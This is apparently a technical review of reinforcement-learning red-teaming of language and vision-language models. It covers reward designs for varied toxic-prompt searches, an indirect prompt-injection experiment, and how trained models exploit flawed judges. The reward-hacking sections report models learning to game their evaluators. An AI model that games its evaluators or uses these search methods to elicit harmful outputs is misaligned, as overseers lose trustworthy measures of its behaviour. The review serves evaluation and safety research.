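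However, the published figures for GPT-4o conflict. The comparison gives it a failure rate of 34.47% on the trained generator's questions, but in a separate test of several models it answered 83.86% of the generator's questions correctly, a failure rate of 16.14%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also had a failure rate of exactly 34.47% after four rounds, so the comparison may report the Qwen model's result under GPT-4o's name. If GPT-4o's true failure rate is 16.14%, the trained generator's lead over the 72B model with templates shrinks from 20 points to 1.5. If the Qwen model answered all the questions in the comparison, the 20-point lead stands but is not evidence about GPT-4o.

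The measure of variety is also weak. Xu and colleagues report the share of distinct questions about each photograph, which was 91.5% for the trained generator. Each photograph gets one question per ability, so most of the 24 questions would differ anyway. A generator that asked about 20 additional objects in every photograph could still score 100%, because repeating a question across photographs doesn't lower the score. The fixed list of abilities does guarantee that the search attempts all 24, which a reward for failure alone would not.

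### When questions stop working on other models

Xu and colleagues tracked the failure rates of the target and three other VLMs during training. The target's failure rate kept rising, but the other models' rates peaked at around the fourth round and then sometimes fell, so the researchers stopped training at that point.

A likely explanation is that the generator first learns to exploit weaknesses that many VLMs share, such as counting in a crowded scene. Once it asks about these regularly, it can raise its score further only by finding weaknesses specific to the target model. Questions about those then replace some of the general ones. A developer testing a single model can therefore continue training past the fourth round, but someone building a test for many models should stop when the failure rate of the other models levels off.

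People answered all of the questions from the fourth-round generator correctly. The other VLMs did worse:

| Model | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 30.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.55 |

Qwen3-VL-32B, one generation newer than the target model, still failed on about a quarter of the questions. The published table gives results only for the trained generator's questions, not for ordinary ones, so it does not show how much of each failure rate comes from training the generator. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, might fail often on any questions of this kind. If the three models used to choose the stopping point are also among these five, the results will be slightly too favourable, because the researchers picked the round that worked best on those three.

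Average failure rates also cannot show whether two models fail on the same questions. If the failures of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-32B were unrelated, they would overlap on about 9% of the questions (34.47% × 26.22%). A much higher overlap would suggest shared weaknesses. Repeating the questions that only the target model got wrong would help separate weaknesses specific to it from chance errors.

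### Whether current models still fail in these ways

Xu and colleagues describe four recurring problems. VLMs count badly when there are more than five objects, say "yes" too often, make mistakes on questions about hypothetical additions, and change their answer when the question's point of reference changes. The models they tested were no longer among the strongest by late 2026, and the evidence on newer models differs between the four problems.

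#### Counting

Many newer models still have trouble counting larger numbers of objects, but they don't share a limit of five. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, asked nine models to count black dots on a white background. They measured the largest number each model could count exactly at least 80% of the time. This was between 3 and 7 for six models (including GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.5), 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher effort.

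Objects in photographs were harder to count than dots. The nine models gave the exact number 59–92% of the time when the picture had 2 to 10 objects, but only 11–52% of the time when it had 8 to 80. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score on the larger counts, 52%. Since it had succeeded with 150 dots, this suggests that much of the difficulty lies in telling real objects apart.

Stronger models also fail when a scene contains mirrors or glass. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv et al., 2026) asked models to count every visible appearance of an object, including reflections. The correct answers averaged about 11, and GPT-6 Astra was off by 3.0 on average and Gemini 3.7 Flash by 2.7, compared with 0.04 for people. The researchers chose the photographs because reflections or glass complicated the count, so these errors do not indicate how the models do on ordinary pictures.

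#### Saying "yes"

Older VLMs have a well-documented bias towards "yes". In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), Chan, Suresh and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three tests where about half the correct answers were "yes". *VaPR* (2025) reports the same tendency in Qwen2.5-VL, the family that Xu and colleagues trained against. After preference training on other data, the models in *VaPR* began to favour "no".

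Work on text questions suggests that newer models are not all biased toward the same answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas and found that the form of the question often affected the answer, but differently across models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". A yes/no template that reveals one model's errors may therefore overstate another's accuracy. A tester can check for this by asking each question in two forms, one with "yes" as the correct answer and one with "no".

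Newer models still accept false premises in questions about images, which is a related problem. Zhou and colleagues asked, for example, whether the cancer in a scan was serious when the scan showed no cancer. Even with unmodified inputs, Gemini 3 Flash failed on 34% of such questions and GPT-5.2 on 21.5%, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on only 11.5%.

#### Hypothetical additions and reference points

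There is less evidence on hypothetical additions. *VMDT* (2025) asked models that answer questions about videos how many collisions there would be if one were removed, and found that many had difficulty with this kind of counting question. Subtracting one is easy, so a model that answers incorrectly may have miscounted the collisions in the video.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) includes a control that helps separate the two. Its main questions ask for the total after adding objects to those in a photograph. The control uses no picture and instead states that a set has four members, then asks for the total after adding three. A model that passes the control and counts the objects in the photograph correctly, but fails the combined question, has trouble connecting the picture with the addition described in the question. *FuzzingRL* could use the same check to sort its failures.

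None of these newer tests compares pairs such as "closer to you" and "closer to the camera", so they do not show whether current models still change their answers when the wording changes. This would be easy to test, because when two questions mean the same thing, different answers reveal a failure even if the tester does not know which answer is right.

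## Searching for harmful outputs without repeating one kind

Searches for toxic or unsafe replies usually take their reward from a harm classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is harmful. They use a classifier because a toxic reply has no correct version to compare it with, unlike a count, which a judge can check against the photograph. The threshold for a failure is often a probability of 0.5.

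Perez and colleagues used the reward −ln(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when p is 0.5, 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so it is highest for replies that the classifier rates as almost certainly offensive. With this reward, their agent settled on questions about being invisible. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) describes similar repetition in automatic searches on image generators.

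### Why reward alone favours repetition

Suppose an agent can ask about ten topics. Questions about sport draw a toxic reply 60% of the time, and questions about each of the other nine topics do so 50% of the time. If every toxic reply earns a reward of 1, the expected rewards per question are:

- all ten topics equally often: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51
- sport only: 0.60

Training for reward therefore pushes the agent towards sport, although it then misses nine of the ten failure modes.

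Repetition can also develop when two topics work equally well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the probabilities of two outcomes, i and j, change under idealised training:

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · Aᵢ − pⱼ · Aⱼ

Here A is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the average reward. Because the formula multiplies each advantage by the outcome's probability, a more frequent success gets a larger boost. Suppose 30% of an agent's questions are about sport and 20% are about food, all of which draw toxic replies, while the other 50% are about the weather and never draw toxic replies. The average reward is 0.5, so sport and food both have an advantage of 0.5, but the right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, which favours sport. Solving the equations for this example shows that when 99% of the questions succeed,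 82% are about sport and 17% are about food.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model counteracts this, but Sinha and colleagues note that it needs careful tuning. In the ten-topic example, the agent starts by asking about every topic equally often. Under the best-policy formula behind direct preference optimisation, it ends up asking about sport 23% of the time when β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1 and 94% of the time when β is 0.02. The weaker penalty raises the success rate from 52% to 59% but removes almost all the variety.

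Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome occurs. In the ten-topic example, the agent would then ask about sport 12% of the time and about each other topic 10% of the time. They tested the method on grid puzzles, reasoning tasks and molecule design, but not on red teaming. With free text, a tester would first have to decide which questions count as the same outcome, because few questions are worded identically.

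### Rewarding novelty

An early remedy was to reward the agent for asking something new. If the bonus is w times the share of its earlier questions that were on other topics, asking about all ten topics gives an average reward of 0.51 + 0.9w, while asking only about sport still gives 0.60. The agent therefore does better by varying its topics when w is above 0.1. But if sport succeeded 90% of the time and the other topics only 10%, w would have to exceed 0.8, and a novel but harmless question would receive nearly as much reward as a successful one.

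Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used a more detailed version of this bonus. For a question x and a reply y, the reward is

R(y) − β · drift − λ₀ · ln π(x) + λ₁ · B_words(x) + λ₂ · B_meaning(x)

R(y) is the classifier's toxicity score, and the drift term penalises departure from the starting model. The third term, an entropy bonus, is larger for questions that the current policy π is unlikely to generate. B_words falls as the question shares more short runs of words with earlier questions, and B_meaning falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. The λs are weights. The two novelty terms keep falling as a question is repeated, while the entropy bonus does not depend on past questions.

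The agent was GPT-2, a language model with only 137 million parameters. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the curiosity-driven agent drew about as many toxic replies as an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its questions were more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its questions were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped more with these models because toxic replies were harder to find.

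Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes a language model pick unlikely words more often, increased variety, but the curiosity-driven agent still produced far more. The entropy bonus alone had little effect. Rewarding variety in the target's replies also worked less well, because old questions can still produce varied replies. The variety scores are not independent evidence, because the agent, like Jain and colleagues' questioner, was rewarded for much the same thing they measure.

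In the best-known result, the agent found 196 prompts that led LLaMA2-7b-chat to give replies a classifier rated as toxic. Meta had trained this model to avoid toxic replies, and it had scored 0% on a fixed toxicity test. The published examples cast doubt on the count of 196. In one, the model politely explained that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gave this a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, the model wrongly claimed that a child cannot do anything for a parent, which scored 85%. Few people would call these odd or false replies toxic, so the agent may have been finding new ways to fool the classifier.

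### Starting from varied goals

In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the task into two steps. First, a language model writes a long list of goals, each with a question for checking whether a reply meets it. A harmless example is getting the target to recommend daily exercise, with the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" This step is easy because the goals only have to be varied. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train an agent to achieve the goals.

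The agent makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier ones. Each attempt earns

R = success × closeness × novelty × brevity

Closeness is the similarity to a sample attempt written for that goal, which keeps attempts at different goals from becoming alike. It applies only to the first attempt. From the second attempt on, novelty applies instead:

novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt at the same goal)

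To compare style instead of subject matter, the researchers first remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goals. They include brevity because an agent can make an old attempt look new by adding arbitrary text.

Multiplying the terms prevents a high score on one from making up for a very low score on another. An exact copy of a fully successful attempt has a success of 1 and a novelty of 0, so its reward is 0. An attempt with 0.4 on both gets 0.16. Adding the terms would instead give the copy the higher reward, 1 compared with 0.8.

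The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with three training runs per method. In the table, success means that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged the reply, and the variety scores are based on distances between embeddings.

| Method | Success (%) | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96 ± 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
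| Curiosity-driven | 69 ± 42 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attempt each | 89 ± 5 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, novelty of style | 79 ± 13 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The varied goals and the closeness term produced most of the gain in overall variety over ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on several attempts mainly made the style more varied. The comparison with the curiosity-driven agent is weak because a spread of 42 points over three runs suggests that at least one run largely failed. Beutel and colleagues also found that the curiosity-driven agent's attempts looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their variety score.

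The full method had a 79% success rate, but when the researchers checked replies against the specific goals, only 3% met them. During training, the success term was the average of the goal check and the moderation score, so an agent could earn half the maximum by provoking any harmful reply and ignoring the goal, which it mostly did.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The agent had to insert text into material the target was reading, such as a web page, to make the target do something unrelated to the user's request. Here the goal check was the only measure of success. The full method met 35% of the goals, with a variety of 0.20, close to the prompted model's 0.23. Varied goals are therefore most useful when the agent can earn reward only by pursuing them.

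### Later attempts to keep the search varied

Another approach is to train the agent to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of always seeking the highest reward. Two equally successful prompts should then be equally likely. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) did this by training the agent as a generative flow network (GFlowNet). The training was sensitive to its settings, partly because it has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts.

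Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid that estimate by comparing prompts in pairs. The loss for prompts x₁ and x₂ is

[ ln( π(x₁) / π(x₂) ) − ln( R(x₁) / R(x₂) ) ]²

If x₁ and x₂ have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is zero when the agent is twice as likely to write x₁ as x₂. The total cancels out, as the normalising constant does in direct preference optimisation. The new method found 134 distinct successful prompts and had a success rate of 92%, while the earlier GFlowNet found 17 such prompts.

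This approach is especially vulnerable to classifier errors. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers can score gibberish at 0.2 to 0.3. Since far more strings are gibberish than sensible questions, an agent that followed such scores exactly would write almost only gibberish. The researchers therefore give no reward to prompts containing very improbable words, and ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal.

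Repetition is still a problem in recent experiments with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an agent and its target in alternation and found that the agent settled on a narrow set of approaches. A bonus for less predictable wording helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another technique kept the choice of tokens varied but did not change the dominant approach. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead, because an agent can reword the same idea endlessly, much as Jain and colleagues' questioner could ask "How many" about one object after another.

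Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in three runs of a similar set-up. The agent wrote eight attempts at each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how far apart the attempts at each request were. By the end of training, this spread had fallen by 37–39%, while the success rate of first attempts against the original target had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%. The share of near-duplicates had risen from at most 4.5% to 13–21%. Some of the fall in spread is probably because the attempts got longer, and longer attempts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attempts of similar length, the fall was 28–32%.

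The requests stayed varied throughout, so varied goals alone do not prevent an agent from pursuing each one in much the same way. In two of the three runs, spread rose by 41% and 66% before falling, so a short trial could have suggested that training increases variety. Tava ended the runs after seeing interim results, which makes the statistical intervals somewhat too favourable. Tava also did not include a run with a fixed target.

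Adding a novelty reward does not reliably solve the problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for writing attempts that differed from the untrained model's. In one set-up, this made successful attempts more varied and helped the agent succeed more often on goals it had not trained on, though slightly less often on the training goals. In another, training collapsed and the agent rarely succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test other weightings of the two rewards.

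### Pictures that lead a model to continue toxic text

With vision-language models (VLMs), a search can also change the picture. Wang and Ma (2026) asked in *RedDiffuser* whether a picture makes a VLM, in this case LLaVA-1.5-7B, more likely to continue a partly toxic text in a toxic way. The text stays fixed, and the agent is a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, that learns to generate the accompanying picture.

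The search has two stages. A language model first proposes descriptions of pictures, keeping each new one as long as the target's continuation becomes more toxic and stopping when it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then changes how the diffusion model draws from the chosen descriptions. Each denoising step is an action, and the reward arrives once the picture is finished:

R = toxicity + λ · alignment

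Toxicity is the average of six scores from the Detoxify classifier, including insult and threat. Alignment measures how well the target's description of the picture matches the intended description, which discourages the agent from drawing something unrelated.

The reward does not quite match the reported failure rate, which counts a continuation as toxic if any of the six scores exceeds 0.5. A continuation that scores 0.9 on one attribute and 0 on the rest counts as a failure, but its average is 0.15. That is lower than the 0.225 average of a continuation that scores 0.45 on three attributes and 0 on the other three, which does not count as a failure.

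Wang and Ma trained the agent on 132 texts and held back 1,067 others from the same benchmark. They also scored the continuations with a second classifier, Perspective, which was not used in the reward. The table gives the percentage of continuations that were toxic, and for reinforcement learning it gives the range over four values of λ.

| Picture shown with the text | Training texts, Detoxify | Training texts, Perspective | Held-out texts, Detoxify | Held-out texts, Perspective |
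|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 53.0 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Picture without a search | 55.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 75.6 |
| Search over descriptions | 64.1 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.8–68.7 | 58.3–62.1 | 78.3–79.5 | 77.5–79.3 |

The rise from 58.0% to 68.7% that Wang and Ma emphasise is the difference between using no picture and the best reinforcement learning result. The search over descriptions had already reached 64.1%, so reinforcement learning added about six toxic continuations. Under Detoxify, three of the four values of λ did worse on the training texts than the search over descriptions.

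The held-out texts give a more reliable estimate because there are more of them and the agent did not train on them. Under Detoxify, the rate of toxic continuations was 8.9 points higher with the best setting than with text alone. Most of that increase, 6.1 points, comes from adding a picture without any search. The search over descriptions adds 0.9 points and reinforcement learning adds 1.9, or about 20 continuations. The two classifiers agree, which makes it less likely that the agent merely exploited a quirk of Detoxify.

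The absolute rates may also be too high. In the paper's example, LLaVA repeats the toxic opening before continuing it. If the classifier scored the whole reply, it could flag the reply for the repeated words even when the new part was harmless. Scoring only the added words would remove this problem.

Two other models also produced toxic continuations more often when shown the pictures made for LLaVA. Under Detoxify, the rate rose from 76.2% with text alone to as much as 81.3% for Gemini-1.5-flash, and from 15.0% to as much as 41.9% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Wang and Ma did not show these models the pictures made without a search, so Llama's large increase could mean that the agent found a weakness the models share, or that Llama is more likely to produce toxic text whenever a text comes with a picture. All three models are from 2023 or 2024, so these rates don't show how current models would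 behave.

The study also doesn't measure variety. The fixed texts ensure a range of situations, but the agent could still use the same visual device in many of its pictures. Grouping the successful pictures by what they show, and testing each group on new texts, would reveal how many different failure modes the agent found.

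## Checking that a found failure is real

Some reported failures are not mistakes by the target model. Suppose a photograph shows four cups, one of them half hidden by a jug. If the agent asks who owns the cups, the question is invalid because the photograph doesn't show the owner. If the agent asks how many cups there are and the target model correctly answers four, a judge that overlooks the hidden cup will mark the answer wrong. If the target model answers three, that is a real failure. Unless the judge can tell these cases apart, the agent earns the same reward for each.

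The judge can also mark a wrong answer as correct. The agent then gets no reward for finding a real failure and learns to search elsewhere, so a weakness that the judge shares with the target model may never appear in the results.

### Why a search magnifies the judge's mistakes

The better the target model, the larger the share of reported failures that are false. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. If the target fails on half of the questions, 95% of the reported failures are real. If it fails on only 5%, every 100 questions produce on average 4.75 real failures and 4.75 false ones, so only half of the reported failures are real.

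An agent that learns from the judge makes this worse, because it can steer towards the judge's mistakes. Suppose the target fails on 5% of questions about any subject. The judge catches 95% of these failures, but it also marks as wrong 2% of correct answers about colours and 40% of those about reflections. By switching from colours to reflections, the agent would raise the reported failure rate from about 7% to 43%, even though the target fails equally often on both.

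Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained models to write medical answers that a judge model scored against lists of criteria. They compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models not used in training. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the weak judge gave undeserved credit on only about 10% of all criteria, so a test at the start would not have revealed the scale of the problem.

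Not every mistake has this effect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the trained model can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that, with the judge's error rate held fixed, reward hacking increased as more prompts shared the same error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against various flawed judges and used an exact program to score every output. The model exploited some of the flaws, but training against a language-model judge did no harm because that judge's errors preserved the ranking of the outputs.

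In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind of bad answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. Predictions based only on how often the judge accepted each kind of answer were right in just 6 of those runs. The researchers had fine-tuned the models to produce the bad answers, and models without this fine-tuning exploited nothing within 300 training steps.

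A tester could make a similar prediction for a question writer. If 30% of its questions are about colours and the judge wrongly marks 5% of the answers to them as failures, colour questions produce 1.5 false failures per 100 questions asked. If 1% are about reflections and the judge wrongly marks 40% of those answers as failures, reflection questions produce only 0.4. The question writer would probably exploit the colour error first, even though the judge is much worse at reflections.

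Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where correct answers earned little reward. An agent testing a strong target is in a similar position, because few of its questions earn reward by exposing a real failure.

In these experiments, the model writes answers and is rewarded when the judge accepts a wrong one. An agent searching for failures is instead rewarded when the judge rejects a correct answer, so a lenient judge is harder for it to exploit but also makes the search miss more real failures.

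### How three searches checked their failures

Jain and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking as the judge that provided the reward during training, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge that determined which questions and failures counted in the results. A question that exploited a quirk of the Qwen judge would count as a failure only if Gemini made the same mistake. Using a second judge does not recover failures that the Qwen judge missed during training. Such misses may be common because the target models also belong to the Qwen family.

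A valid question had to be grammatical, not combine several questions, depend on the photograph, and have one clear answer. The question the trained questioner produced about a traffic light near a train and a stop sign seems to break the rules against combined and ambiguous questions.

The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of five crowdworkers per example. They report 80% agreement on whether a question was valid, over 2,000 samples, and 75% on whether the target had failed, over 1,200 samples. Most questions are valid, so Gemini and the crowdworkers would often agree on validity by chance. If each accepted 83% of the questions, chance agreement would be 72%, and 80% is only about 28% of the way from there to perfect agreement. With a failure rate of about 48%, chance agreement on failures is 50%, so 75% is halfway to perfect agreement.

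In *FuzzingRL*, Xu and colleagues used human judges during training as well as at the end. They asked GPT-4o to judge each answer five times. If at least four verdicts agreed and each of those had a stated confidence of at least 90%, they accepted the majority verdict. Otherwise a person decided. GPT-4o agreed with people on 88.12% of the high-confidence cases and 61.14% of the rest, so the rule separated easier cases from harder ones.

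If half of the cases had passed the confidence test, the combined labels would have matched human judgement about 94% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o alone. But asking the same model five times mainly tests its consistency. If GPT-4o confidently repeats a mistake, no person sees the case, and the agent can learn to produce more like it. The published failure rates avoid this problem because people label the final results, but the training effort spent on false failures is still wasted.

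Sagar and colleagues relied most heavily on a single judge in their October 2024 follow-up, where GPT-4o provided the only reward. They reported no comparison of its scores with human ratings. They tested three learning algorithms with the same judge and image generator, and each picked a different combination of words as the worst. The algorithms may have explored differently, or GPT-4o's scores may have been too noisy to identify the worst combination. Having people rate new pictures from all three combinations would help settle this.

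### Correcting the failure rate

A tester who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the reported rate. Let a be the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures, b the share of correct answers that it wrongly marks as failures, and f the true failure rate. The reported rate p is then

p = a · f + b · (1 − f)

and solving for f gives

f = (p − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's two rates on a sample that people have also labelled. Its confidence intervals allow for sampling error in both the test set and the labelled sample.

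For example, Jain and colleagues report failure rates of 47.58% for the trained questioner and 32.20% for the untrained one. If the judge is right 75% of the time on both failures and correct answers, then a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, and the true rates are (0.4758 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 45% and (0.3220 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 14%. Uniform error therefore halves the apparent gap. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the sampling error.

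However, an overall agreement of 75% does not imply these values of a and b. The table shows the true rates under different assumptions about the judge.

| Assumption about the judge | Untrained questioner (%) | Trained questioner (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 32.2 | 47.6 | 15.4 |
| Right 75% of the time on failures and correct answers | 14.4 | 45.2 | 30.8 |
| 25% of all verdicts are false failures | 7.2 | 22.6 | 15.4 |
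| 25% of all verdicts are missed failures | 57.2 | 72.6 | 15.4 |
| More false failures on the trained questioner's questions | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the judge catches 90% of real failures for both questioners, but it wrongly fails 7.4% of correct answers to the untrained questioner and 29.4% of correct answers to the trained one. These errors would create the whole reported gap, even though the judge would agree with people on 92% and 76% of the questions, at least as often as Gemini did. A single agreement figure for all methods therefore cannot rule out that the judge's errors caused the gap.

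Judges tend to make more mistakes on harder questions. *Variation in Verification*, a study of text problems that Gupta and Joshi summarise, found that a judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The trained questioner's questions were also more complicated than the untrained one's. The human study by Jain and colleagues is the best evidence against the last row of the table, because it supported the ranking of the methods without relying on Gemini.

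The assumption of uniform 75% accuracy also doesn't hold for expert iteration, which had a reported failure rate of 23.67% against the 8B target. If Gemini, the judge, had wrongly failed 25% of correct answers there, the true failure rate would have to be below zero, so it must have wrongly failed a smaller share.

Applying the same correction to every group can make a comparison worse when the judge's error rates differ between groups. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge was much worse at separating right from wrong answers for Gemma, and the shared correction amplified the effect of this difference. Correcting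 each model separately avoided the false confidence but left too much uncertainty to tell which model was better.

### How well vision-language models judge

Even recent models have difficulty judging answers about a picture without a reference answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. On average, the judges rejected only 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to easy questions.

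Gemini 3 Flash, the final scorer for Jain and colleagues, rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 6.1% of correct ones. These rates cannot apply to the photographs in their study, because the measured failure rate could then be at most 40.6%, even if every answer were wrong, and they reported 47.58%. Gemini was probably more accurate on everyday photographs. Because a judge's error rates can differ between sets of questions, testers need to measure them on their own questions.

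Explanations made the judges more lenient. When Cai and colleagues added plausible explanations to the same wrong answers, the average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 29.7%. A target model that explains its answers may therefore appear to fail less often than one that makes the same mistakes without explanation. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped them detect more wrong answers on average, but the benefit varied between judges.

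*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that some judges barely use the picture when choosing between two answers. Removing it lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. The judges tended to prefer the more detailed answer even when it was wrong, although the same models often answered correctly when asked the question directly. Accuracy rose by up to 9.8% when the judge first used the picture to correct the candidate answers, then compared them with the corrected version. The newer judges that Cai and colleagues tested made more use of pictures. Replacing the pictures with blank ones made these judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 comparisons.

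The evidence on GPT-4o, which both Xu and colleagues and Sagar and colleagues used to provide rewards, is also mixed. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared web-browsing agents based on text records and screen recordings. It agreed with people 68% of the time, and 79% of the time without the recordings, a difference of about three of the 25 tasks. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o and a smaller version judged whether verbs described 100 pictures. Both accepted verbs more often than the human labelers did.

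Judges do much better when the task is narrow. *VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to check whether descriptions of visual puzzles correctly identified the objects, layout and answer options. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions, which is 86% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

A held-out judge, which takes no part in training, can expose reward hacking, as the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues did. But it is not fully independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *VRIQ*, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4% of the labels. GPT-5.2 disagreed with people on 7.2%, so Claude must have given the same label as GPT-5.2 in almost two-thirds of those cases or more (at least 4.6% of all labels). Adding more judges may not help much. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine judges were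 worth only about two independent votes.

Human audits can reveal errors that models share. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked visual work similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.866. But in a human audit, Sonnet's scores correlated with human scores at −0.259 on 24 visual items, compared with 0.790 on 24 text items. Twenty-four items are too few to show that the visual correlation is negative, but enough to show that Sonnet's visual scores needed further checking.

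An audit can also give a corrected failure rate directly. For each questioner, a tester could have people check a random 100 of the reported failures and a random 100 of the answers that the judge accepted. These auditors should first decide whether each question is valid, and should not see the judge's verdict. In an invented example, suppose they confirm 70 of the reported failures and find 10 failures among the accepted answers. With a reported rate of 47.58%, the corrected rate is 0.4758 × 0.70 + 0.5242 × 0.10 = 38.5%, with a standard error of just under 3 points. Auditing each questioner separately prevents harder questions from creating a false gap between questioners. The estimate also doesn't require dividing by a small number.

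The strongest protection against false failures is to use questions whose answers are known in advance, such as questions about computer-generated scenes or about altered pictures that people have checked. This also removes most invalid questions, but it limits the search to questions that someone can prepare this way.

Even when the correct answer is known, the tester has to recognise it in the target's reply. Gupta and Joshi report that answer-matching programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, four versions of such a program accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. An agent searching for failures could exploit this by asking questions whose correct answers can be written in many ways. Restricting replies to a number or a choice from a list prevents most of these wrongful rejections.

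Testers can also repair the judge when they see the agent exploiting it. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to produce outputs that its judge wrongly accepted, and adding a style check stopped this. But Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. After changing the judge, a tester therefore needs to audit the agent's new questions, since the agent may have found another flaw.

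## When reinforcement learning beats simpler automatic search

A tester needs a search only when trying every input would take too long. In the Stable Diffusion experiment of Sagar and colleagues, trying every input would have been faster than searching. At about 1.5 seconds per picture, one picture for each of their 567 prompts takes 14 minutes, while their 1,000-step search took 25. If they had spread the search's 1,000 pictures evenly across the 27 word combinations, each would have had 37, enough to estimate its share of men with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Generating 85 pictures per combination, enough to distinguish a 65% share of men from 50%, would have taken 57 minutes. These estimates average over the templates, so opposite biases in two templates could still cancel out.

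### The size at which learning starts to pay

Sagar and colleagues measured only computing time in their test on 15,625 combinations, so the test does not show when reinforcement learning becomes more worthwhile than simpler search. Their running times do allow a rough estimate.

In 12 hours, a tester can cover about 340 combinations with Stable Diffusion, at 85 pictures per combination. AlexNet classifies 1,000 photographs in about 10 seconds, so it can cover about 105,000 combinations in the same time, at 40 photographs each. The tester could therefore finish the grid of 15,625 combinations with AlexNet, which would take under two hours, but not with Stable Diffusion, which would take 23 days.

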